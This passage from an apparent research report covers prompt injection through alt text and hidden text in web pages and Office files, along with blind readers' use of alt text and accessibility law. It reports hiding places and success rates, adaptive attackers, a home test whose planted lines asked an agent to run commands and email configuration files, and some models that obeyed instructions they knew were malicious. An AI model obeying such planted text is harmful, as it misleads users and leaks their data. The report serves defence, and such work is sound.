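| Hidden text | 34.0% | 27.0–41.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 23.2–36.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 21.0–34.0% |
| Invisible (zero-width) characters | 23.2% | 17.5–29.0% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 7.2–12.4% |

Web developers use ARIA labels to name things such as buttons for screen readers. Instructions planted in alt text worked about three times as often as those in ARIA labels, and nearly as often as those in hidden text. The prompt had told the models not to follow any instructions in the pages. Guo and Wei don't explain why ARIA labels did so much worse, but fewer of them may have survived the conversion from web page to text.

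In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) found no effect from alt text. They made 141 web pages, each with an instruction hidden in one of eight places chosen at random, and asked two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, to summarise them. Llama followed the hidden instruction on 41 pages and Gemma on 22. In every case, the instruction was in the page's meta tag, an HTML comment, transparent text or a hidden script. Neither model followed instructions in alt text or ARIA labels, which were also among the eight hiding places.

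Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in results. If the random choice put alt text on about 17 pages, and alt text really worked 27.8% of the time, all 17 would fail in about one of every 250 such experiments. The two experiments used different models and instructions, and either could matter.

Whether the model receives the HTML around the text may matter too. Verma and Yadav gave their models the full HTML along with the visible text, so the input showed that the instruction was inside an image tag. Guo and Wei broke the pages into passages first, which may have removed that clue.

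A larger study supports this explanation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports testing 13 models on 100 hidden instructions from real websites, with each page in four forms. The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when the page was plain text and 1.1% when it was HTML. Excluding runs where the HTML page was too long for the model to process raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%. According to the paper, the models followed fewer instructions in HTML because it contains signs that a piece of text is hidden, which plain text lacks.

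The same could be true of Office files, where a model may be more likely to obey instructions in alt text that arrives as plain text than in alt text it reads in the XML, next to its label. This is a guess based on web pages, and it may not apply to false information. A false sales figure might be just as convincing when labeled as alt text, because sales figures belong in the alt text of a sales chart.

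### Newer models and persistent attackers

The models Guo and Wei tested, such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, are old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models follow fewer hidden instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the small models followed the hidden instruction in 4.2% of runs, while the closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. The commercial models also pointed out the instruction in about a quarter of runs. In six cases across all the models, a model recognised the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

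Such low rates can understate the risk, because nobody adapted the instructions to the model being tested. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 32,000 prompt injections that a browsing agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Replayed unchanged, they worked on only a few per cent of tasks. When an automated attacker could observe each failure, rewrite or move the instruction and try again, the attacks succeeded 78.79% of the time on average.

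Someone planning to send a malicious Word file could do something similar by hand. They could upload drafts to the assistant they expect the recipient to use, read the summaries and change the alt text until it works.

However, Chen and colleagues give no direct evidence about alt text. They kept only pages where the instruction appeared in both a screenshot and the page's text, which seems to rule out instructions that exist only in an alt attribute.

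### A case where the attack failed

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test in which planted alt text had no effect. Saxton, who runs a set of AI agents at home, published a fake council web page about bin collections in September 2026, with six instructions for AI assistants on it. One was in the alt text of an image. The others were in an HTML comment, undisplayed text, white text, a one-pixel element and a visible note. The instructions were meant to make an assistant run a command, email his configuration files to an outside address, and tell him that a £52 subscription was free, among other things.

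Saxton then asked his system about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could run commands and send email. The extractor had dropped the alt text and the comment, so the model received only four of the six instructions. In all three runs, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. He checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

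The instruction in the alt text failed here because the extractor kept the text between HTML tags and discarded the attributes inside them, including the alt text. An instruction in an Office file's alt text could reach the model if the converter keeps alt text.

The model refused the other four instructions, which is encouraging, but this was in only three runs on one page. The instructions were also easy to recognise as attacks, since a page about bins has no reason to ask for someone's configuration files. Even the false price was part of an instruction. Saxton didn't test a page that simply gave the wrong price in its alt text, which would have been more like Li's compliance report. He doesn't rely on the refusals, because the next page will have different wording.

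### Attacks outside the laboratory

People hide text from human readers to influence AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* counts 15,387 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on 11,722 web pages. Many were meant to disrupt programs that copy web pages or to keep them away from personal information, and 48 were attempts to promote a job candidate. Only one of the 15,387 instructions was in the alt text of an image tag.

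Examples from job applications are closer to Li's. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, remarks that applicants already use white text on a white background. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes real résumés whose hidden text included lists of skills, an account of a data engineering job and a certification. These planted claims contain no instructions for a model to refuse. The résumés were PDFs, and most of the examples used white or very faint text.

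None of these studies or news reports describes a real attack through alt text in a Word or PowerPoint file. There may have been none, since white text is easier to add and reaches more models. But such an attack would be easy to miss, because the recipient could take a false figure in the alt text for the author's mistake.

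## How do blind readers use alt text, and can machine descriptions replace it?

Blind readers depend on alt text to learn what a picture shows, but authors often leave it out or write something useless. AI tools can now describe pictures, and many blind people use them every day. These tools help most when a picture has no alt text. But they make mistakes that a blind person can't easily catch, and they can't supply facts that the author knows but the picture doesn't show.

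### What a listener hears at a picture

What a listener learns about the sales chart depends on what is in the description field:

| Description field | What the listener learns |
|---|---|
| "Bar chart. Sales rise from 40 units in January to 65 in March." | The trend and both figures |
| Nothing | There is a picture |
| "Chart" or "sales-q1.png" | There is a picture, probably of a chart |
| The figures, followed by three paragraphs of background | The figures, and then a long speech |
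| An unedited machine description, such as "A bar chart with three blue bars" | The type of chart, but no figures |

The machine description here is invented, and a good model might well read out the figures too. BCcampus' *Missing Alt Text*, a guide for teachers, includes a recording of a screen reader handling three pictures, one with no alt text, one with poor alt text and one with good alt text.

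WebAIM warns that the labels and figures in a real Office chart, though stored as text, don't usually become part of its alt text. The author has to type the important figures into the description or put them in a table near the chart.

### Why long alt text is hard to use

*Long Alt* (Roselli, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a photo of a cat that became famous online for being long. The alt text describes the cat in one sentence, then tells its life story, with footnote numbers and a web address, and ends with newspaper headlines in Japanese and Chinese. A sighted person could skim this in a few seconds, but a screen reader delivers it as one unbroken string.

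In the body of a document, screen reader users can jump between headings and move through a sentence word by word or letter by letter. Roselli points out that they can't do this in alt text, because it has no structure. Line breaks have no effect, the screen reader may skip special characters, and the author can't mark a passage as being in another language. Someone who misses a number halfway through may have to hear the whole description again. Roselli is writing about web pages, but Office also stores alt text as a plain string, so the same limits probably apply.

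For this reason, guides tend to recommend short alt text. Prairie View A&M University suggests about 120 characters, so that older screen readers can read all of it. The description of our sales chart has 62 characters. A description of twelve months' sales for three products would need far more, and would be very hard to follow by ear. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) also treats alt text as a concise description, and mentions structured text or data as an option for more complex content. A table next to the chart lets a listener go straight to the March figure. Sighted reviewers can also see the table and check it.

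### Would a blind reader notice a planted instruction?

A screen reader would read aloud an instruction planted in the chart's alt text, so a blind colleague who listened to the end could notice it, even though the sighted manager can't see it on the slide.

The colleague may not get that far, because many people who use screen readers don't read a long page from start to finish. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) reports answers from 1,780 people, most of them blind. To find information on a long web page, 67.8% start by moving through the headings, and only 9.7% start by reading the page through. They may read Word documents differently, but someone who jumps from heading to heading could miss a picture. JAWS, the main screen reader of 55% of respondents, also skips some Word pictures when the user moves line by line. Even a listener who reaches the chart may move on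 after the first sentence, so an attacker's instruction is more likely to go unnoticed at the end of the alt text.

Odd alt text isn't a reliable sign of an attack either. Roselli says that anyone who has worked in accessibility for long has found web code, scripts and whole encoded files in alt text. The strings that Johnson and colleagues generated to control a web agent would probably sound like gibberish when read aloud, and a listener could easily mistake one for another such accident.

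A planted instruction also burdens the people who need the description, because they must either listen to it or skip the picture and risk missing the real description. Sighted readers aren't affected. Nobody seems to have tested how often blind readers catch planted instructions, so it would be unwise to rely on them as a safeguard.

### How often alt text is missing or useless

There is little good data on alt text in Office files. Blackboard Ally's *Unpacking Course Content Accessibility* (2019) analysed 21 million items from 700,000 courses and found that 77.9% of images had no alt text, down from 80% five years earlier. It covers course material of all kinds, including documents and presentations, but doesn't give a separate figure for images in Word or PowerPoint files.

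The US General Services Administration (GSA) asks federal agencies each year how accessible their technology is. GSA's *Findings* for the 2025 fiscal year list missing text alternatives among the common defects in the agencies' most-viewed content, which includes web pages, documents and videos. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, 38% of the electronic documents that agencies tested met the accessibility requirements, compared with 72% of public websites. The true figures may be lower, because agencies that test only a narrow part of their content often report better results, according to GSA.

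Data on alt text is much better for the web because WebAIM checks the home pages of the million most popular sites every year. The share of images with no alt text fell from 33.6% in 2019 (WebAIM, 2019) to 18.5% in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025). Of the images with alt text in 2025, 13.4% had questionable text, such as the word "image", a file name, or a repeat of the text beside it. In total, almost a third of the images had missing or poor alt text.

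These automated checks can't determine whether a normal-looking description is useful. For *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs* (2024), researchers ran an automated checker on 19,997 academic papers, and 8.5% passed its test for alt text. They then examined the alt text from 1,536 of the papers that had passed. Only five had alt text that described the figures in useful detail.

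Alt text is better in fields where authors care about accessibility, but still not good. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) cites an audit of publications on accessibility and human–computer interaction, which found that around half of the figures with alt text had uninformative descriptions.

These figures matter for judging machine descriptions because a blind reader often has no other description of an image. Comparing machine descriptions only with carefully written alt text would therefore be misleading.

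### What blind readers want

About 60% of respondents to WebAIM's 2026 survey already use AI to generate image descriptions, and half use it for detailed analysis of complex images. Only 8.2% chose none of the AI uses listed.

In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse the answers about visual descriptions. They report that 79% of the blind and low-vision participants used AI to describe pictures or read text from them, and about half of these users did so at least once a day. Neither survey had a random sample, so these percentages may not hold for blind people in general.

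People who use these tools don't necessarily want them to replace accessible content. WebAIM asked whether better assistive technology or more accessible websites would do more to improve web accessibility. More accessible websites were chosen by 83.9% of respondents, slightly less than in 2024, and better assistive technology by 16.1%. The question was about accessibility in general, not alt text, but the result suggests that most respondents still want authors to make their content accessible.

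Participants in the foundation's survey asked for more accurate and more comprehensive descriptions, and for control over the level of detail. Alt text can't offer that control because the author has to choose one description for everyone. One listener may want to know only that sales rose, while another wants the figure for every month. A vision-language model can give a short description first and then answer questions.

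The best argument for machine descriptions is probably their thoroughness. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) recounts a study in which Rudaiba Adnin and Maitraye Das interviewed 19 blind people about generative AI. The interviewees valued the descriptions from Be My AI, an app feature built on GPT-4, as more thorough than what sighted helpers usually offered.

Privacy is an argument for keeping alt text. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 60% of visual description users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool didn't save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI. A blind employee may also not be allowed to send a picture from a confidential report to an outside service. Alt text is already in the file, so the employee can read it without sending the picture anywhere.

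### How Word and PowerPoint write descriptions

Office can also generate alt text while the author is still working on the file. It used to do this automatically with the Azure Vision model, but the results were often generic or missed important context, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds AI-Powered Alt Text to Word and PowerPoint*. In November 2025, *Richer alt text in Word and PowerPoint, powered by generative AI* (Salma, 2025) announced a replacement based on generative AI for Word and PowerPoint on Windows.

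Whether Office describes a picture automatically now depends on the computer. Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed to run AI models, generate a description as soon as the author inserts a picture. The model runs on the device, so the picture doesn't leave it. On other computers, the author has to ask for a description in the Alt Text pane or the Accessibility Assistant. Office then sends the picture to a Microsoft model in the cloud, which writes the description. Microsoft says it doesn't keep the picture or use it to train models. The cloud service works in dozens of languages, but the model on the device writes only in English.

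In both cases Microsoft wants the author to review the result. On a Copilot+ PC, the suggestion appears at the bottom of the new picture. Neowin's *Word and PowerPoint get automatic, on-device Alt Text on Copilot+ PCs* explains that the author can select Approve to keep it, or Edit to open the pane and change it. Office labels generated descriptions with a warning that they may be inaccurate. Microsoft doesn't say whether the label stays in the file after the author approves the text, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the author or the software wrote it.

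Approving a suggested description takes one click, and a busy author could easily approve one that is vague or wrong. An author who reviews it carefully has a big advantage over a blind reader who generates a description later, because the author can see the picture and knows what it is for. Prairie View A&M University also advises authors to shorten the suggestions, which often exceed the university's 120-character limit.

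According to Microsoft's help page, the model uses only what is visible in the image, so it doesn't read the paragraph above the chart or the title of the slide, although Salma calls the new descriptions "context-aware". Microsoft also says not to use the feature for financial, legal, medical or employment decisions, and recommends human-written descriptions for critical uses. If a colleague is going to put the March figure in a budget, the author should write the chart's description or at least check every number in it.

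### How accurate are machine descriptions?

Microsoft says it tested its models on photos, diagrams, screenshots and infographics, using human reviewers and automated checks, but its help page doesn't give an error rate. The company warns that descriptions may be worse for blurred, abstract, low-contrast or visually complex pictures.

The foundation's survey shows how accurate people think these tools are. Of the 622 people who used AI visual descriptions, 8% rated them extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate and 29% somewhat accurate. The survey also asked whether a description had ever contained a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder:

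| Group | Users | Harmed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision | 290 | 61 (21%) |
| Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 (9%) |
| Not disabled | 164 | 15 (9%) |

One person used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and said it would have caused serious filing mistakes if a human hadn't checked. Another asked for the directions on a tube of medicated cream and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mention of tablets made that error easy to catch, but a wrong number of daily applications would have sounded normal.

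Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more harm than sighted users because they can't check descriptions by sight and may use them for more important things, such as medical information. More frequent use may also explain part of the gap. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on these tools daily, compared with 9% of sighted users, so they had many more chances to encounter a bad mistake.

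These figures don't measure how often a model would misdescribe a chart in a Word file. The survey counts people who had ever come to harm, not wrong descriptions, and both examples above involve reading printed text. The answers date from July to October 2025, and models have improved since then.

The ratings suggest that some errors go unnoticed. Among people who used visual descriptions, 59% of disabled users and 52% of nondisabled users rated them mostly accurate. For automatic captions of speech, the figures were 50% and 59%. In *The AI Quagmire*, the main report on the survey, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a sign that disabled people can detect errors in captions better than errors in visual descriptions. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. More than a third of the disabled people who used visual descriptions were sighted, and the difference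 in ratings is small.

Models that sound equally sure of everything don't help blind users check their answers. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports research showing that models often answer blind users without any sign of uncertainty, even when they are guessing. Most research on how people judge AI output has studied sighted users, according to *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues), and many tools for explaining that output depend on vision.

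A model may describe the same picture differently when asked again. One blind job applicant in the foundation's survey had to take a picture-based test and used ChatGPT to describe the pictures, but the descriptions kept changing. The applicant thought this might be why they didn't get the job. A changing description is at least a sign that something is wrong. Alt text written by a person can be wrong too, but every reader of the file gets the same words, and a sighted colleague can correct them once for everyone.

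### What the author knows and the picture doesn't show

The right alt text depends on where an image is used as well as what it shows, so a model given only the image can't always write it, even if it describes every picture perfectly. *Explaining alt text* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards. The same image of a globe should have the alt text "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's site.

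James Madison University also advises staff that AI usually receives only the image, so it can't reliably determine why the author included it. The university adds that an incorrect description can be worse than none because it gives the listener false information.

Part of this problem comes from how people use the models, so the objection that AI can't understand context is too broad. Office's generator gets only the picture, but an assistant that can see the whole slide might infer from the title "Sales after the January price cut" why the chart is there. A model given the university's home page could probably label the globe correctly.

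Other facts aren't in the document at all, so even a model with better vision couldn't recover them. Whoever made the sales chart may know that the March figure is provisional, or that its unlabeled bar stands for exactly 65 units. Someone who adds a photo of a new director knows the director's name. Microsoft says its generated alt text is not for identifying people, and it blurs faces for privacy, so the description might be only "a person standing at a lectern".

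A good way for an author to write alt text is to have a model draft it, then check the draft against the picture and add whatever only the author knows. For a reader whose file has no alt text, a machine description is usually much better than no description. But machine descriptions can't fully replace authored alt text, because some of its content exists nowhere else.

### When a blind reader asks an assistant about the file

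In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 37.1% of respondents said they use AI to summarise web pages or documents. These users face the errors above, plus any the assistant introduces when it converts the file.

Suppose a sender has changed 65 to 95 in the sales chart's alt text, and the blind colleague asks an assistant for the March figure. The converter passes the alt text to the assistant, which answers 95. To check, the colleague opens the slide, and the screen reader also says 95. This seems to confirm the figure, but both answers come from the same alt text, which a sighted person could check against the bars.

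The colleague could get a second source by asking a sighted person, looking for the number in a visible table, or giving a vision-language model the picture without its alt text. The model could misread the chart, but its answer wouldn't come from the alt text. If it output 65, the colleague would know something was wrong, but not which number to believe.

An assistant given only images of the slides would miss accurate alt text as well as false alt text. The colleague would then have to rely on the model's reading of the bars and would lose anything the author had added in the description.

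If the converter drops both the chart and its alt text, the assistant may summarise the slide without mentioning the chart. A sighted reader who opened the file would notice the omission at once, but a blind reader who relied on the summary might never learn that the chart existed.

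## What does accessibility law require of images in Office files?

Public bodies in the United States and the European Union must provide, or will soon have to provide, text alternatives for meaningful pictures in many of the Office files they publish. Many businesses that sell to European consumers must do the same. Deleting alt text from one of these files before publishing it would usually break the rules. It is less clear whether an organisation may delete alt text only from the copy that a language model reads. Offering an AI summary instead of alt text is risky, because US rules rarely allow a separate accessible version.

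### What the standard requires of a picture

Most of these laws take their technical requirements from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). WCAG consists of testable rules called success criteria, graded A, AA or AAA. Laws usually require the A and AA criteria.

Criterion 1.1.1, at Level A, applies to pictures. Microassist's *ADA Title II Revision* quotes its opening, which says that non-text content presented to the user needs a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". Alt text that just says "Chart" would probably fail this test for the sales chart because it leaves out what the chart is meant to show. A description with a planted 95 in place of 65 would arguably fail too, since it contradicts the picture.

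The figures can go in the body text instead of the description field. WCAG's definition of a text alternative also allows a short label that refers the reader to a fuller description elsewhere, and its example is a chart described in the next paragraph. An author could write "Bar chart of first-quarter sales, described below" as the alt text and put the 40 and the 65 in the body text. A model would then receive the figures even if the converter dropped the alt text.

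Decorative pictures don't need a description. Under a clause that GPII DeveloperSpace reproduces from an older text of the European standard, if a picture is pure decoration, serves only visual formatting or isn't presented to users, the author must make sure that assistive technology can ignore it. In Word and PowerPoint, the author can do this by marking the picture as decorative. Leaving the description field empty probably isn't enough, because a screen reader may still announce the picture.

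This clause is also relevant to planted text. Pandoc passes on a picture's description even if the file hides the picture or marks it as decorative. The criterion doesn't require a description in either case, so a converter could probably drop these descriptions without removing anything the standard requires. The exception would be a meaningful chart that its author marked as decorative by mistake.

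WCAG was written for web pages. W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)* explains how to apply it to other documents and to software, and W3C found that most criteria need little or no change. Criterion 1.1.1 applies as written, according to a summary by the accessibility consultancy TetraLogical (2024). The guidance sets no requirements, so a Word file must meet the criterion only where a law or contract requires it.

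### Who has to comply, and from when

| Law | Who it binds | Office files covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Title II rule | State and local governments | Files they provide online, with exceptions | 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more; 26 April 2028 for smaller governments and special districts |
| US health department rule | Organisations that receive its funding | Files they provide online, with exceptions | 11 May 2027 with 15 or more employees; 10 May 2028 with fewer |
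| US Section 508 | Federal agencies | Public files and many internal ones | January 2018, for the current standards |
| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public sector bodies | Files on their websites, except many published before 23 September 2018 | September 2020, for all websites |
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses that provide certain consumer products and services | Files on the websites they use to provide those services, except those published before 28 June 2025 | 28 June 2025 |

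### US state and local governments

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people. *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024), a Department of Justice rule under Title II, sets WCAG 2.1 Level AA as the technical standard for the web content and mobile apps that these governments provide, including through contractors.

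Web content includes what the rule calls conventional electronic documents, which it limits to PDFs, word processor files, presentations and spreadsheets. Some commenters wanted a more flexible definition that could keep up with new technology, but the department preferred a fixed list so that governments and disabled people could predict which files it covers.

Suppose a city posts the slide with the sales chart on its website, and the chart shows sales of bus passes. From the city's compliance date, the chart needs a text alternative, even if a contractor made the slide. The rule has five exceptions, whose text ILRU's *Public Entities* reproduces:

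- archived web content
- documents that were already online before the compliance date, unless people currently use them to apply for or take part in a government service
- content posted by third parties, unless they post it under an arrangement with the government
- password-protected documents about a particular person, their property or their account
- social media posts from before the compliance date

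The exception for older documents covers many Office files. The University of Washington's *Preexisting Conventional Electronic Documents* gives the example of an event flyer that the university posted as a Word document in 2024, which doesn't have to be accessible. A Word form from the same year would have to be accessible if students still use it to apply for something.

If a resident uploads a Word file to a public comment page on the city's website, the third-party exception probably applies, so the city wouldn't have to check or correct the alt text. A planted description could therefore stay in a file on an official website. The exception covers only what third parties post themselves, so it doesn't apply if the resident emails the file and city staff post it.

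Even when an exception applies, a government may still have a duty to a particular reader. In a Department of Justice example, if a person with low vision asks for an accessible version of town meeting minutes from 2011, the town must still address the request under older ADA rules. Large print might be enough for one person, while another might need an electronic version that meets the relevant parts of WCAG.

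### The move to 2027 and 2028

Larger governments originally had to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice (2026) issued an interim final rule that took effect immediately and moved both Title II dates back by about a year.

The department gave several reasons. School and college associations had complained about the cost and the lack of staff, and the department concluded that it had overestimated what governments could do in time. It had also expected more from technology. It wrote that generative AI does not yet reliably automate the repair of inaccessible content at scale, and that governments have been using AI to produce large amounts of new content that may be inaccessible. The department based these conclusions on letters and its own observations, and the rule cites no test of how well AI writes alt text.

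Accessibility and disability organisations opposed any delay. They argued that even complex material can be accessible if its makers plan for it from the start, and that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of discussion. The department accepted that some disabled people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them during the extra year.

The delay also gives governments another year to post documents that will count as "preexisting", because that exception depends on the compliance date. The University of Washington now lists 26 April 2027 as its cut-off. A report posted in December 2026 without alt text could remain exempt unless people need it to use a service.

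The new dates appear in eCFR's *Requirements for web and mobile accessibility*, the government's online copy of the regulation. Nordqvist (2026) still gave the same dates on 28 November in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*. The dates could change again. The department says it will consider proposing changes to the rule's substance during the extra year. If it proposes none, and nothing else justifies a delay, it expects to apply the rule on the new dates. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Recommends That DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the department's legal powers and that the department should withdraw it.

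Title II already requires governments to make their online services accessible, but the specific duty to meet WCAG 2.1 doesn't start until 2027.

The Department of Health and Human Services has a parallel rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act for organisations it funds. These include private hospitals, small clinics, social service providers and universities, many of which Title II doesn't cover. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved this rule's compliance dates back by a year too. It took effect on 7 May 2026, four days before the original first deadline.

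Documents account for much of the compliance burden. Counties told the government in a survey that repairing PDFs was slow and expensive, though only 18 counties responded. The health department sympathized with concerns about costs but rejected one provider's view that the rule brings no material benefits.

### US federal agencies

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act binds federal agencies. Its current standards apply WCAG 2.0 at Levels A and AA to electronic documents, including criterion 1.1.1. The U.S. Access Board's *ICT Testing Baseline for Electronic Documents* includes letters, email messages, spreadsheets and presentations in its definition of a document.

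Agencies must make all their public documents accessible, as well as internal documents in nine categories of official communication, such as training materials, forms and policy announcements. Images in an onboarding presentation therefore need alt text even if nobody outside the agency sees them. A rough draft that two colleagues send each other probably falls outside the nine categories.

Section 508 goes further than the Title II rule because it can apply to a federal agency's internal documents. The Title II rule concerns services that governments offer to the public online, so an internal city slide deck seems to fall outside it. A blind city employee would have to rely on employment law, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations.

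### The European Union

EN 301 549 is a technical standard for accessible products, websites, software and documents. Its chapter on documents that are not web pages repeats criterion 1.1.1 almost word for word. The standard is not legally binding by itself, but it matters because EU laws and public contracts refer to it.

For public bodies, the main law is the Web Accessibility Directive of 2016. It covers Office files on their websites but exempts those published before 23 September 2018, unless people need them for active administrative processes. An old Word form for a parking permit would not be exempt if the council still used it.

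The European Accessibility Act of 2019 applies mainly to businesses. It covers services such as consumer banking, online shops, e-books and parts of passenger transport, and products such as computers and payment terminals. Service companies with fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt. If a bank posts a Word guide to its savings accounts in 2026, the Act probably covers it. A sales presentation that circulates only inside the bank is not a consumer service, so the Act doesn't cover it.

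The European Accessibility Act requires an alternative presentation of non-text content but doesn't prescribe alt text, so on paper a business has somewhat more freedom than a US city. But a business that follows EN 301 549 has to meet criterion 1.1.1.

Each EU country enforces the Act through its own law. *European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026) describes court cases, warning letters and checks by regulators in the first seventeen months, but reports no fines in the public trackers. It is a marketing company's overview and covers websites, so it offers little guidance on how regulators would treat a Word file.

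### Deleting alt text from a published file

The texts are clearest about removing alt text. If the city removes the description of its bus pass chart and publishes the slide, the chart has no text alternative, and the slide fails criterion 1.1.1 unless the chart was decorative. The Department of Justice's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* explains the rule with a nearly identical example, in which a government posts an informative image without alt text and a blind person may have no way of knowing what it shows.

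Fear of prompt injection is not among the five exceptions. The city could claim that keeping alt text would cause an undue burden or fundamentally alter its service, but it would have to prove the claim. The head of the city government, or someone they designate, would also have to consider all available resources and explain the decision in writing. Proving the claim looks difficult, because the city could leave the published file unchanged and clean only the copy that goes to a model.

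The Title II rule also excuses failures that have minimal impact on access. A missing description of a photo of a bus might qualify, but a missing description of a sales chart probably wouldn't, because the test is whether disabled people can still get the same information with similar ease, speed, privacy and independence. If the figures were also in a visible table, the city would have a better argument, though keeping a short description that points to the table would be simpler.

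Content counts as archived only if it is not altered after the date of archiving. A city that ran a script to delete alt text from its archive might therefore lose the exception for every file the script changed. This is an inference from the definition, as the Department of Justice doesn't discuss this case in its explanation of archived content.

Correcting suspicious alt text in a file that an organisation publishes is the safer response, because it would remove the planted sentence and still meet criterion 1.1.1.

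### Deleting alt text only from the model's copy

Suppose the city leaves its slide unchanged but runs a website assistant that answers questions about city documents. A program removes all alt text from a temporary copy before the text reaches the model.

The Title II rule defines web content as the "information and sensory experience to be communicated to the user" through software such as a browser. The temporary copy goes to a model and no user opens it, so it probably isn't web content. The published slide still has its image description, which a blind resident can listen to.

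The Department of Justice's treatment of databases slightly supports this reading. The department left database files out of its list of document formats partly because data that people aren't primarily meant to read raises few accessibility concerns. Neither blind nor sighted people can read such data, so neither group has an advantage, and the same is true of the model's temporary copy. But the department was deciding which file formats to list, and alt text, unlike raw data, is meant for people to hear.

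The assistant's answers reach people who can't see the chart. If a blind resident asks how many passes the city sold in March, the assistant may reply that the document doesn't give the number. A sighted resident who gets the same reply can look for the number in the chart.

It isn't clear that this would violate the technical standard. WCAG covers whether people can perceive, operate and understand what is on a page, and a plain-text answer that omits the March figure could meet every criterion. The blind resident would have a stronger argument under the older ADA duty to communicate effectively with disabled people. The city could reply that the accessible slide was one click away, especially if the assistant had linked to it. The rule's text doesn't settle the matter, and a court could reasonably side with either party.

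The answer also depends on who runs the assistant. When a resident uploads the slide to a general chatbot, the city doesn't control how the chatbot converts the file. The Title II rule covers a technology company's product only when a government provides it, for example under a contract. Title III of the ADA applies to businesses that serve the public, but the Department of Justice withdrew its early work on a web standard for them in 2017.

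Federal agencies also have a duty under Section 508 to give disabled employees access to information comparable to what other employees have, unless this would be an undue burden. If an agency's assistant strips alt text and also ignores pictures, a blind employee might argue that only sighted colleagues can get the missing information by looking at the pictures. The agency would have a good answer if the original file had proper alt text and the employee could open it easily. This too is an inference from general wording.

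Removing alt text from files on arrival is harder to defend than removing it from a temporary copy. If a mail filter deletes alt text from every Word attachment before delivery, blind employees never receive the descriptions. The Title II web rule probably doesn't cover internal email, but an employer's duty to accommodate disabled staff might require keeping the original available.

### Offering an AI summary as the accessible version

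The city might instead publish the slide without alt text and put an AI summary next to it. WCAG's term for a separate accessible copy is a "conforming alternate version". Illinois DoIT's *Conforming Alternate Versions* lists a text-only version of a web page and a transcript of a multimedia presentation as examples.

The Title II rule allows conforming alternate versions only where the content itself cannot be made accessible because of technical or legal limitations. The department worried that separate versions would segregate disabled people and give them a worse experience, and that governments would fail to keep both versions up to date. EdLaw shows the limit unchanged on 1 September 2026, and CustomsMobile's *Conforming alternate versions* shows the same limit in the health department's rule. Anyone can add alt text to a chart in PowerPoint, so the city could hardly claim that making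 its chart accessible was impossible.

A summary would have trouble qualifying as a conforming alternate version, because such a version must contain the same information and functions as the original, and a summary leaves things out on purpose. If the assistant writes a new summary for each visitor, the city also can't check in advance that each one includes the March figure.

Another, more flexible provision permits other designs or methods that give "substantially equivalent or greater accessibility and usability". A city might argue that a tool that describes the chart and answers follow-up questions is better than one fixed sentence of alt text, and some blind readers would agree. The city would need evidence that the tool was accurate and easy to use for this content. The doubts about generative AI expressed in the interim rule would not help the city's case, though they concern large-scale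 document repair, not a well-tested tool for describing charts.

According to ADA Compliance Pros, a compliance consultancy, the department has already rejected a broader version of this idea, a request to let governments offer an equally effective alternative method of access when a product is inaccessible.

AI descriptions are more likely to be enough when somebody requests an old document that falls under an exception. The government's duty then depends on the person and the document, as with the minutes from 2011. A full, accurate description that staff have checked might be enough for some requests, but a quick summary probably wouldn't be if the person needed exact figures.

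A government can also use a model to draft alt text. Criterion 1.1.1 requires the text to serve the same purpose as the picture, regardless of who or what wrote it, so the city would still be responsible for a draft that got the March figure wrong.

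## What is gained and lost by deleting alt text before a model reads the file?

Deleting alt text from the model's copy of a file stops attacks that plant false claims or instructions there, because the model never receives them. It also removes every accurate description. An assistant that works only from text may then have no information about a chart except, at best, that the document contains one.

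The most developed defence of this kind is Prism, which Li built to counter his own attacks. Prism rebuilds the text that a sighted reader sees in the default view and passes only that to the model, so it removes alt text along with other hidden text.

### How Prism rebuilds the default view

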